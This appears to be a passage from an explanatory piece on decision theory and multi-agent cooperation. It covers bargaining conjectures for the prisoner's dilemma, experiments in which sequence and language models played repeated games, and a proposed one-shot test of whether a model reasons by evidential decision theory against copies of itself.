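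This argument applies to games with one outcome that is best for everyone, and even there it is only a conjecture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can also settle on unequal deals, and they may use up their passwords while still demanding too much. For two players, the conjecture is that they end up either near an outcome that neither can improve on without hurting the other, or with a player getting only its guaranteed minimum, as in mutual defection. Copies at least share the same prior, so neither is likely to lower its demands much sooner than the other.

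The proven result is more limited. As the agent's patience grows, its average reward comes to at least match the reward guaranteed by any true hypothesis on its list. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to the starting situation, which rules out opponents that never forgive a defection. It also covers only hypotheses that specify which moves are possible, without assigning them probabilities. Haggling takes many rounds with the same partner, and extending it to agents that meet a new opponent each round is an open problem.

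### Tests on trained models

Experiments with modern sequence models have so far mostly used repeated games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), from the Google group that developed the theory of embedded agents, trained sequence models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a varied set of opponents. The models learned to adapt to each opponent during a game, which left them open to extortion by opponents that exploited this adaptation. When the models exploited each other in this way, they learned to cooperate. This mechanism depends on each player being able to respond in later rounds to what the other has done, so it would give them no reason to cooperate in a single-round game. It also doesn't require the players to be copies.

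*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) is closer to the twin dilemma because it varies what the players are told about their opponent. Four language models played a repeated public goods game, in which each player earns more by keeping its points, but the group earns more if everyone contributes. In one condition, the models were told that they were playing another AI agent, and in the other, that they were playing themselves. This changed how much they contributed, but the direction depended on the setting. An agent that applied EDT consistently would have had reason to contribute more when told that it was playing itself. But because the game was repeated, a model might also have changed its contributions because it expected a different response in later rounds.

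A one-shot test would remove that explanation, but the experimenters would have to control how alike the two players were. Two instances of a language model with the same prompt have the same policy, but they can still make different moves because each usually chooses its words with separate random draws. Their policies may also differ if their prompts do, for example if one prompt calls the model "player A" and the other calls it "player B".

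Suppose a model cooperates 70% of the time when told that it faces a copy with the same prompt, and 50% when told that it faces an unrelated program. Two copies would average 1.7 points each in the first case. The difference in cooperation rates would show that the description of the opponent affects the model's policy. Experimenters could then change the payoffs to find out whether the model was comparing conditional payoffs or repeating a familiar argument about twins. If a lone defector got 2.5 points and the other payoffs stayed the same, an EDT agent would cooperate when the chance of a match was above 5/7. With 5 points for a lone defector, the threshold would be 5/6. A model that computes EDT's answer should change its move when the stated chance of a match crosses the threshold for the payoffs it was given.
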